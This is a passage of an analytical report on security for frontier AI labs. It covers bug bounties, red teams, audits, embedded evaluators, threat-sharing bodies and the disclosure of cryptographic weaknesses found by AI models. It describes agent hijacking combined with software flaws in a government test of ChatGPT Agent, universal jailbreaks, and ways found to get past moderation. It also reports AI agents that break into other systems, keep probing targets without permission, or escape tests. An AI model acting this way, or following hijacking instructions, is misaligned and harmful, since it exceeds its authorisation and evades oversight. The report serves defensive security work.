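Even the earlier date might be too late. The standard's main use case is a lab approaching fully automated AI research, and the standard cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, AI research will probably be fully automated before any lab reaches SL5. RAND warned in 2024 that rapid AI progress would require much larger security investments "starting today".

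### Does a voluntary standard bind anyone?

None of these documents binds private labs by itself, but contracts can require labs to follow them. Wiley Rein points out that procurement rules already require American government contractors to follow SP 800-53, and that SP 800-161, on supply chains, applies to some purchases. If NIST finishes its guideline for AI data centres, the government could make following it a condition of contracts too. This would give the government influence over labs that want its contracts, though perhaps only over the systems that serve it.

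Under the SL5 standard, a lab's contracts would also pass security requirements on to its cloud company, the cloud company's subcontractors and their suppliers. But the lab could still drop the standard when it became inconvenient, unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator required it.

RAND has described several stronger arrangements. A government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or authorise particular developers for federal use. An industry consortium could certify companies that comply. Companies could also regulate themselves, with more help and intelligence from government.

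Certification by a consortium would probably be the quickest to start, since the Task Force has already brought together many of the necessary people, but it would leave the labs partly judging themselves. Only the first arrangement covers a lab that doesn't want to take part, and that lab's competitors have the most reason to worry about the cost of security.

### Does publishing the details help attackers?

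Attackers can learn from a public standard what defences to expect. The SL5 draft also lists the problems its writers can't solve, such as detecting poisoned data, and a foreign intelligence agency could use that list to choose a method of attack. Respondents to the British call were asked to keep their replies unclassified and high-level, and to leave out sensitive security details.

Publishing the standard does little to weaken the strongest defences. A hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data, or a wall that blocks radio signals, works just as well if the thief knows about it. Attackers as capable as OC5 probably know most of the general weaknesses already. The standard cites two old American government specifications on radio emissions from copies on private websites, so anyone has long been able to read them.

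Secrecy would also keep the requirements from many of the people who have to meet them. Chip designers, builders and equipment makers need precise specifications, and outside researchers need to read the requirements to find mistakes in them. A sensible compromise is to publish the requirements but keep each site's details private, including its floor plan, its exceptions to the rules and the behaviour that triggers an investigation of an employee. Chip designers don't need to know those triggers, and an insider who knew them could avoid them.

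## How do outsiders test a lab's defences?

Labs use several kinds of outsiders to attack or inspect their defences and find out whether they work. Freelance researchers look for flaws in return for rewards, called bug bounties. Red teams attack the company under contract. In a purple-team exercise, the attackers work alongside the lab's defenders, who find out immediately which attacks they missed. Auditors compare the company with a list of requirements, and government testers can draw on intelligence about foreign hackers. Since October 2026, Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company.

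| Form | Access | Who pays | What the public usually learns | What it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | What any customer or stranger has | The lab, for each flaw | Some flaws, after repair | Flaws in products and exposed systems |
| Hired red team | Whatever the contract allows | The lab | Almost nothing | Several weaknesses that add up to a break-in |
| Purple team | The same, with defenders taking part | The lab | Almost nothing | Attacks that set off no alarm |
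| Audit | Documents, interviews, samples of systems | The lab or a regulator | A certificate or summary | Missing or broken controls |
| Government test | From public products to secret prototypes | The government | A summary | Methods that foreign states use |
| Embedded evaluators | Much like an employee's | Not settled | A report with redactions | Gaps between promises and practice |

### What the bounties cover

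OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders who report flaws in their infrastructure. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. By then it had rewarded 209 reports in about two years, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*.

Separate programmes pay outsiders to find ways the models can be misused. Some focus on universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of questions.

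| Programme | What it covers | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Infrastructure and products | $100,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, abuse of accounts | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, security | Infrastructure and code | No maximum in the written policy |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 in a round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
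| Google | Mainly conventional software and infrastructure | $150,000 |
| Microsoft | Mainly conventional software and infrastructure | $250,000 |

The $7,500 figure comes from Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, and the $50,000 figure comes from OpenAI, which doubled that reward in 2026. The $25,000 figure comes from Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The figures for Google and Microsoft are less reliable because they come from the website Liora, which still lists OpenAI's old maximum of $20,000.

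Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's policy mentions model weights. A flaw that gave access to the weights would presumably count as an infrastructure flaw, but Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists, and never to download data. A researcher who found a way into weight storage would therefore have to stop before testing whether the lab's limits on outgoing data could prevent a theft.

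Anthropic's policy also excludes physical break-ins, compromises involving an insider, and social engineering, such as tricking staff with fake emails. These are reasonable limits on what strangers may try, but they rule out some of the routes a foreign intelligence service would be most likely to use. A bounty can't outbid such a service, since $100,000 is about 0.13% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

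### Legal protection for researchers

Hacking a company without its permission can be a crime, even if the hacker only wants to help. Bounty programmes therefore include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Anthropic offers one for good-faith research, and Liora reports that OpenAI does too.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but the company alone decides whether they did. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. This matters for infrastructure because a lab's systems often run on a cloud company's hardware, and that company could still take legal action against a researcher who touches its machines.

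Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish their findings, but asks them to tell nobody until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline of its own for giving that permission, though it refers researchers to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. The terms for jailbreaks are stricter. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even flaws Anthropic has already fixed.

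### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

The US government centre CAISI carried out one of the best-documented outside tests of a lab's product. It had spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. In July 2025 it began testing the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the result.

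CAISI had early access to the agent, which helped its team understand how it was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new flaws. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites they were logged in to.

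The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws. At first they thought the flaws were useless because the product's other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow hostile instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack got past those protections and succeeded about half the time. The testers reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

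The team needed experts in both conventional hacking and AI to find this attack. A conventional tester might have dismissed the two software flaws as harmless, and someone who tested only the model's behaviour would probably have missed them.

The quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is weak evidence of how fast a lab could fix a cluster, because OpenAI runs the agent itself and one change protects every user. By contrast, some cloud companies still had not installed NVIDIA's fix for the container flaw a year after its release.

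The UK AI Security Institute had much deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the institute could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which described ways to get harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

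By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were much stronger. A universal attack now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which had good reason to publish tests that ended well, but they describe specific flaws and repairs. Few other outside tests of labs have produced as much public evidence.

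### Tests of the clusters themselves

The flaws CAISI found put a user's session at risk, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they gave access to model weights. Labs publish far less about tests of the clusters that hold model weights. OpenAI hired the security firm SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI has not said how far the testers got, what they found or how long repairs took, either for this work or for its 2024 tests of research clusters.

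Much of the public evidence about clusters comes from people who rented them as customers, as Nanos and colleagues did. Their tests covered cloud providers but not the labs' internal systems.

A detailed list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. But a lab could safely publish how many serious flaws a red team found, how long the repairs took, and whether the same team failed on a second attempt. Outsiders would learn more from those facts than from the name of the firm the lab hired.

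### Why a hired team cannot play a top state

Gekker and colleagues write that labs can buy red-teaming that imitates criminal groups (OC3 in RAND's classification) and some leading cyber institutions (OC4), although it is often expensive. They say no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states (OC5).

A state can devote far more effort to an attack than outside testers can to a test. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years. RAND describes an OC5 operation as having about 1,000 specialists, who would put in 3,000 person-years over three years, or 1,200 times as much. A state can also blackmail an employee or plant a flaw in chips at the factory, which no security firm can lawfully do.

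Three of the paper's authors work at Irregular, a red-teaming company. The paper's admission that commercial teams can't imitate a top state attacker is believable because it limits what Irregular can offer.

Gekker and colleagues propose to make up for some of the difference by giving the testers what a state would eventually get for itself. Under their proposal, a test might go like this:

1. The lab puts a dummy file, as large as the real weights, in the same storage. The paper does not specify a target, but a dummy would avoid exposing the real model.
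2. The testers receive an employee's login, entry to the building and full documentation of the systems. They also get network access of the kind that an unknown software flaw would give a state.
3. They try to take the file without being caught. In some tests, the lab's security team does not know that an exercise is under way.
4. They report every weakness, including any they could not exploit.
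5. The lab repairs urgent flaws within two weeks and high-priority ones within four.
6. The testers come back and check that the repairs work.

The CAISI case is a good argument for step 4, because its two flaws looked unexploitable until the team combined them with something else.

A specification would also state how many person-years of expert work the test needs, its budget and which tactics the team may use. Without these details, a lab can hire a small team, forbid the most dangerous attacks and still report that it passed. The team would need to understand AI systems as well as ordinary networks, so that it could test who can access training data and saved copies of the model, or whether an attacker could turn the lab's internal AI tools against the lab.

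Labs can't fix some flaws by the deadlines. No lab can replace the memory chips in a cluster within four weeks, for example, so the specification has to define when a finding calls for a redesign and what the lab should do in the meantime. The specification can't force a lab to repair anything, and Gekker and colleagues leave enforcement to company policy or regulators.

A test that starts with an employee's login can show what a thief could do with it, but not how hard it would be to get. If the testers take the file, the lab has a serious problem, but their failure wouldn't prove the file is safe, because a more skilled attacker might still take it. The lab also has to vet and watch the outside testers, since during the exercise they have the access and knowledge that a spy would want.

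Government red teams could imitate a real state attack more closely because they can draw on intelligence. Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous tests may be more useful than occasional ones. But a lab would be revealing its weaknesses to a government that may also want influence over it, so they would need firm rules on who sees the findings.

### What an audit can certify

An audit covers more of the company than a red team does, but in less depth. The auditor works through a whole list of requirements, while a red team needs to find only one way in. An auditor may read a policy and never check whether anyone follows it. Gekker and colleagues want audit procedures that test the actual systems. They also point out that some risks, such as distillation and poisoned training data, don't fit existing audits, and that many attacks on AI have no reliable test yet.

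Sampling is another weakness. Suppose tenants can reach the management controller on 1% of a cluster's servers. An auditor who checks 50 servers at random has only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, and needs to check 300 for a 95% chance, while an attacker needs to find only one. Software that checks every server daily would do this much better than an annual visit, and would also detect settings that changed after the auditor left.

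A certificate can even make security worse if the lab spends its money on whatever the auditor counts and neglects a bigger risk that is harder to measure. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether different auditors reach the same result, and whether companies with good results suffer fewer incidents. Until someone has done those studies, a certificate is better evidence that a lab has certain controls than that the lab could stop a thief.

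### Who is independent?

Most testers depend on labs for money, access or both. A red team that embarrasses its client may not get the next contract. American law already restricts the consulting services that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit, and Gekker and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI security, along with regular changes of auditor. By that standard, Irregular should not audit the confidential computing design it worked on with Anthropic.

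Donations can create dependence too. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received no money directly from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce says that the gifts came without conditions and that it accepts no money that would give a funder control over its results. Because it disclosed these figures, readers can at least take them into account.

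Transluce wrote its policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could assess a lab while hoping to be hired by it. Under the standard, an evaluator's donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

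Bak-Coleman's best point is that an evaluator who owns no shares in the lab and takes no fee still needs its permission to come back, and may soften a report to get it. Disclosure rules can't remove that pressure, but a legal right of access could, and so could having a regulator choose the evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the lab

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outsiders continuous access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gekker and colleagues mention a similar precedent, the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor.

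Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for letting outside evaluators work inside labs. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the lab may have been using it internally for months, and some of the most serious risks arise during that time. Many risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model, which nobody can see by questioning the model. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator. The argument applies just as well to the security of weights, since an evaluator with an employee's access could find out whether researchers still keep copies on their laptops.

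Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for other labs. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

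Anthropic picks its own evaluators and pays at least one of them, unlike banks and nuclear plants, whose inspectors answer to the state. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

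The labs have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control because they feared for their trade secrets. The ideas included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

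METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

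An embedded evaluator can disagree with its host in public, though readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR was studying how far AI speeds up AI research, and Accenture's announced tasks are to test models and their safeguards. Neither has announced a test of the systems that hold the model weights. The evaluators' accounts also give thieves new targets, so Anthropic has to protect them as carefully as staff accounts.

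### Should the law require it?

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, he outlined a federal law that included embedded evaluators and outside testing with audits. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that the government could also block training or releases.

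David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The criticism has some merit, because a large lab can afford to host teams of evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and Anthropic has already designed a system that other labs might have to copy. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to the largest developers and by letting someone other than the labs choose the evaluators.

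Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and says that following the new rules should not protect a lab from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on this but considers the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry badly inadequate.

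Liability gives labs a particularly weak incentive to prevent the theft of weights. A victim of an attack would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model, identify the lab it came from, and prove that the lab had been careless. A state that steals a model has good reason to hide the theft, and the lab may never discover it. An inspector could find careless practices before anyone exploited them.

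## How do labs share what they learn about attacks and flaws?

A flaw at one AI lab probably exists at others, because labs buy the same GPUs, rent from the same cloud companies and run much of the same open-source software. A warning from the first lab to find it could save the rest from an attack. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

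### How banks and power companies share warnings

Banks and power companies have exchanged warnings since 1999 through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Each ISAC is a membership organisation for one industry. The financial one, FS-ISAC, is a non-profit that banks, insurers and other financial firms pay to join. Suppose one of its banks finds malicious software on a payments server:

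1. The bank sends the ISAC a copy of the software and the internet addresses it was contacting.
2. The ISAC's analysts remove anything that identifies the bank and compare the report with those from other members.
3. They send out a warning with a label that tells recipients how far they may pass it on.
4. Other banks block the addresses and search their own records for earlier contact with them.
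5. If the attack looks serious, the ISAC also alerts government agencies, which may add what they know about the attacker.

The labels come from a scheme called the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP).

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the original exchange |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
| Green | The wider security community |
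| Clear | Anyone |

These labels depend on trust, since no technical control stops a recipient from forwarding a message. *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, is labelled "TLP:CLEAR", so anyone may read it.

Companies also need to know that a report won't lead straight to a fine. The electricity centre belongs to NERC, the organisation that enforces security rules for the North American grid, but NERC keeps the centre separate from its enforcement staff. An AI centre with close links to a regulator would need a similar separation.

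Anonymity will be harder for AI labs than for banks. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so a report from "a large bank" hides its author fairly well. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about an intruder on a 100,000-GPU cluster would almost identify the victim.

### What AI companies have so far

| Body | Members | Notable absentees | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|
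| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | xAI, chip makers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, in confidence |
| Coalition for Secure AI (2024) | 14 founders, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA | Meta and xAI at the launch | Security advice and tools |
| AI-ISAC planned by the US government | None as of February 2026 | Everyone, so far | Threat intelligence, across industries |
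| Open Secure AI Alliance (2026) | More than 120 organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Open tools, and incident reports if members adopt its draft rules |

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to an ISAC for the labs. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have shared or whether any stopped an attack.

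The Coalition for Secure AI has a broader membership and publishes more, but it mainly produces guidance. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) describes its first three projects: finding security risks in machine-learning software, choosing defences to invest in, and checking components from outside suppliers. By its first anniversary, the Coalition had published principles for securing AI agents and a framework for defenders, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary*. A lab could use this guidance to design its defences, but the guidance would not alert it to a recent attack on another lab.

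The Trump administration's AI plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the White House's cyber director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said talks were continuing and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

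An organisation with the same name had already announced its launch at the Kennedy Space Center, in AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025). It promised a secure exchange and round-the-clock tools for responding to attacks. Andersen's comments four months later suggest that the government still considered its own project unfinished.

The US government has also added guidance and groups of its own. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for companies that want to report AI incidents voluntarily. In July 2026, the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would share flaws found by AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). An AI task force followed in October. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise,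 partnership challenges* that CISA, despite its playbook, had no visible part in the task force. With several groups involved, a lab might not know whom to contact with an urgent warning.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres combine reports from several agencies. One for AI would help if it replaced some of the existing information-sharing groups, but otherwise it would add to the problem of having too many.

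### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Alliance on 27 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists the initial partners, of which there were about three dozen. The Alliance had more than 120 members within about a week.

Critics objected that the Alliance started without a charter or any governance. NVIDIA's launch announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, partly supports this objection. It names the partners and their tools and argues for open models, but describes no board, voting rules or duties for members.

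On 2 September, the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that the foundation would provide neutral governance, so NVIDIA no longer runs the Alliance alone. The move does not settle who decides what the Alliance publishes or what happens to a member that breaks its rules.

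OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the Alliance when it moved to the Linux Foundation. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Amodei said at the launch that he had stayed out because he feared people would turn open-weight models into weapons. The Alliance campaigns for such models, so joining would have looked like an endorsement. An incident-reporting body that took no position on open models would have a better chance of recruiting both the labs that support them and the labs that oppose them.

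The Alliance's visible output so far is software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists dozens of contributions, including an NVIDIA program that restricts what an agent can see and do, and an Amazon language for defining an agent's permissions. Anyone can inspect these tools, but members had built several for their own purposes, and most protect agents rather than GPUs, cluster networks or stored weights.

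### What the SAFE guidelines would collect

On 4 August the Alliance published draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) described a proposal that would require members to report three kinds of event: an AI system breaking into someone else's systems or using them without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also have to report certain near misses. A company could not use the excuse that it thought the target was a simulation.

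If a lab's model got out of a test and into another company's storage, the lab would face these deadlines, which combine accounts from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the lab would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the company whose storage the model entered |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about any credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
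| 30 days | Publish the preliminary facts, where security and the law allow |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

The lab would also preserve the model's prompts, the commands it ran, its permissions and the system's settings. Reviewers would then ask whether a cloud company or another supplier had undermined a control the lab relied on. That question is especially useful for clusters, because the lab and the operator each run part of the defence and can each assume the other has closed a gap.

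If the same failure kept happening, SAFE could publish a test or a recommended setting for everyone. One suggested setting would block all outgoing connections by default during tests. Government agencies could observe SAFE's work but not control it.

All three reportable events involve something an AI system did. If human hackers stole a model's weights without using an AI agent, the theft would not clearly count, even though other labs would want to hear about it more than any other incident. A small addition to the draft could cover such thefts.

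SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, and an NVIDIA vice president compared an agent's harness, the software around the model that can monitor everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. In aviation the two are separate: NASA collects voluntary reports of near misses and removes the names, while flight recorders go to government accident investigators. The American aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. SAFE would ask companies for flight-recorder detail but, as Axios noted, offers no formal legal protection in return.

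SAFE is still unproven. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presents the guidelines as a request for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents of this kind, do not have to take part. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but this means less because neither lab is a member.

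### Why companies keep quiet

Lawyers worry about antitrust law whenever competitors meet in private. Passing on a hacker's internet address does little harm to competition, but the antitrust risk grows if labs also discuss when to release a model or which chip supplier to drop, because an agreement on either could look like collusion.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk. It lets companies share signs of an attack and defensive measures with each other and the government, protects them from some lawsuits for doing so, and includes an antitrust exemption. The act expires on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

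Congress has kept CISA 2015, the cyber threat-sharing law, in force through short extensions. The law lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A new AI exchange can hardly promise its members lasting protection while Congress extends the law for only months at a time.

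Even if Congress renews the law, it may not cover everything that SAFE wants to collect. Its wording clearly fits information about a hacker's methods and addresses, but a lab's lawyers might be less sure that it covers a near miss in which the lab's own model was the attacker.

Companies already lost another protection in early 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security disbanded a council that had let them discuss incidents with officials without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. The council's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, launched in June 2026 without those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Fixler and Ummettala (2026), of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warn that the new system could create duplicate meetings without rebuilding trust. On 12 November, Trump's AI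 task force discussed how companies could report attacks without worrying about legal consequences, but Reuters reported no decision, according to EconoTimes.

Even with legal protection, admitting to a break-in is embarrassing for a lab. It may lose customers, and an investor or a rival can use the admission against it. Sharing is also limited because labs keep many details of their clusters secret for good reasons, and some government warnings are classified.

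Labs also have an incentive to free ride by reading other labs' reports and writing none. Suppose it costs a lab $200,000 to investigate an incident and write it up, and the report saves each of nine rivals $100,000. The industry gains $700,000 overall, but the lab that wrote the report is $200,000 worse off. An exchange can discourage free riding by giving members access to detailed reports only if they contribute their own, though a small company with few incidents would need a different rule.

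The shared store of reports would be a target too. SAFE's evidence could include credentials, system settings and a step-by-step record of a successful attack. Secrets like these have leaked before. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, reportedly used a weakness in Windows for years without telling Microsoft. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

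An AI exchange could limit the damage if its data were stolen by storing only what others need to defend themselves and leaving the raw evidence with the lab that was attacked. Review would be slower, because reviewers would have to visit the lab or ask for particular records. The exchange could also wait for the lab to replace exposed passwords and keys before accepting a full report.

### Which findings should stay secret?

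In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells a product's maker about a flaw and publishes it once the maker has had time to fix it. This works badly for weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, because no single company can repair them and replacing the old methods means changing software and equipment worldwide.

Anthropic and OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026 and made different choices for different findings.

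| Finding | What it affected | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES, July | No systems in use | The methods |
| Lattice results, 30 November | Mathematics related to the new encryption standards | Four papers with computer-checked proofs |
| Weaknesses in current encryption, 2 December | Some of the encryption that protects the internet | That they exist |

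In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a single shared key. It did so because no production system was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that the timing was also good because the world is now choosing replacements for its older encryption, and a weak candidate does less harm if someone breaks it before companies adopt it.

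The November papers were closer to systems that people are starting to use. Some new encryption methods depend on how hard it is to find certain points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic's main result was a quasi-polynomial algorithm for some of these problems, whose running time grows much more slowly than exponentially. As an illustration, for a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might take about 10³⁰¹ steps and a quasi-polynomial one about 10³⁰. The algorithm needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet.

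ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main American standards for encryption and signatures that should withstand quantum computers, also depend on lattice problems. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, saw no immediate threat but thought the result too important to dismiss. The other three papers supported the security of some lattice methods, so publication reassured defenders as well as warning them. Two days later the NSA still urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade to the new standards immediately, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*.

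The labs were much more guarded about weaknesses in current encryption. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, says that each lab found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the labs reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to make public. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the labs restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or name the algorithms.

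The government's announcements had caused confusion. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint notice the NSA and two other agencies said they had found no "immediate and widespread" threat. Both statements can be true if an attack is serious but difficult to carry out, though neither notice contained enough information for readers to judge. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

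In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended looking for weaknesses, although labs could avoid such dilemmas by stopping. They said that testing a model before release shows what it can do, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser made a similar case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser wants researchers to disclose dangerous findings carefully but not to slow down, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. People also come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption and could benefit from faster spending on new defences, but the argument does not depend on that.

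The joint statement offers some evidence for Goldwasser's view, because two labs separately found weaknesses within a few months. If they found the same ones, a third lab could probably find them too, and if they found different ones, there are probably more to find. Others could keep looking even if two American companies paused.

The argument for pausing the research is that it creates a secret worth stealing. Like a training method, a mathematical attack can be short enough to memorise, and every extra researcher who knows it adds to the risk. This is a strong reason to keep the team small and its computers isolated, but a weaker reason to stop, since attackers may continue and defenders would then know less about how urgent the danger is.

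When companies cannot replace encryption quickly, it seems right for labs to announce a weakness and withhold the method, but the public must then rely on two labs and a government that also spies on encrypted messages. Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to check, because anyone can see whether it recovers a key. An outside panel could therefore reduce the public's reliance on the labs and government without learning how the attack works. It could create new keys, give the labs only the public halves, and see whether they return the private ones. This would not work for an attack that is still too slow to run.

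### Why this matters for AI clusters

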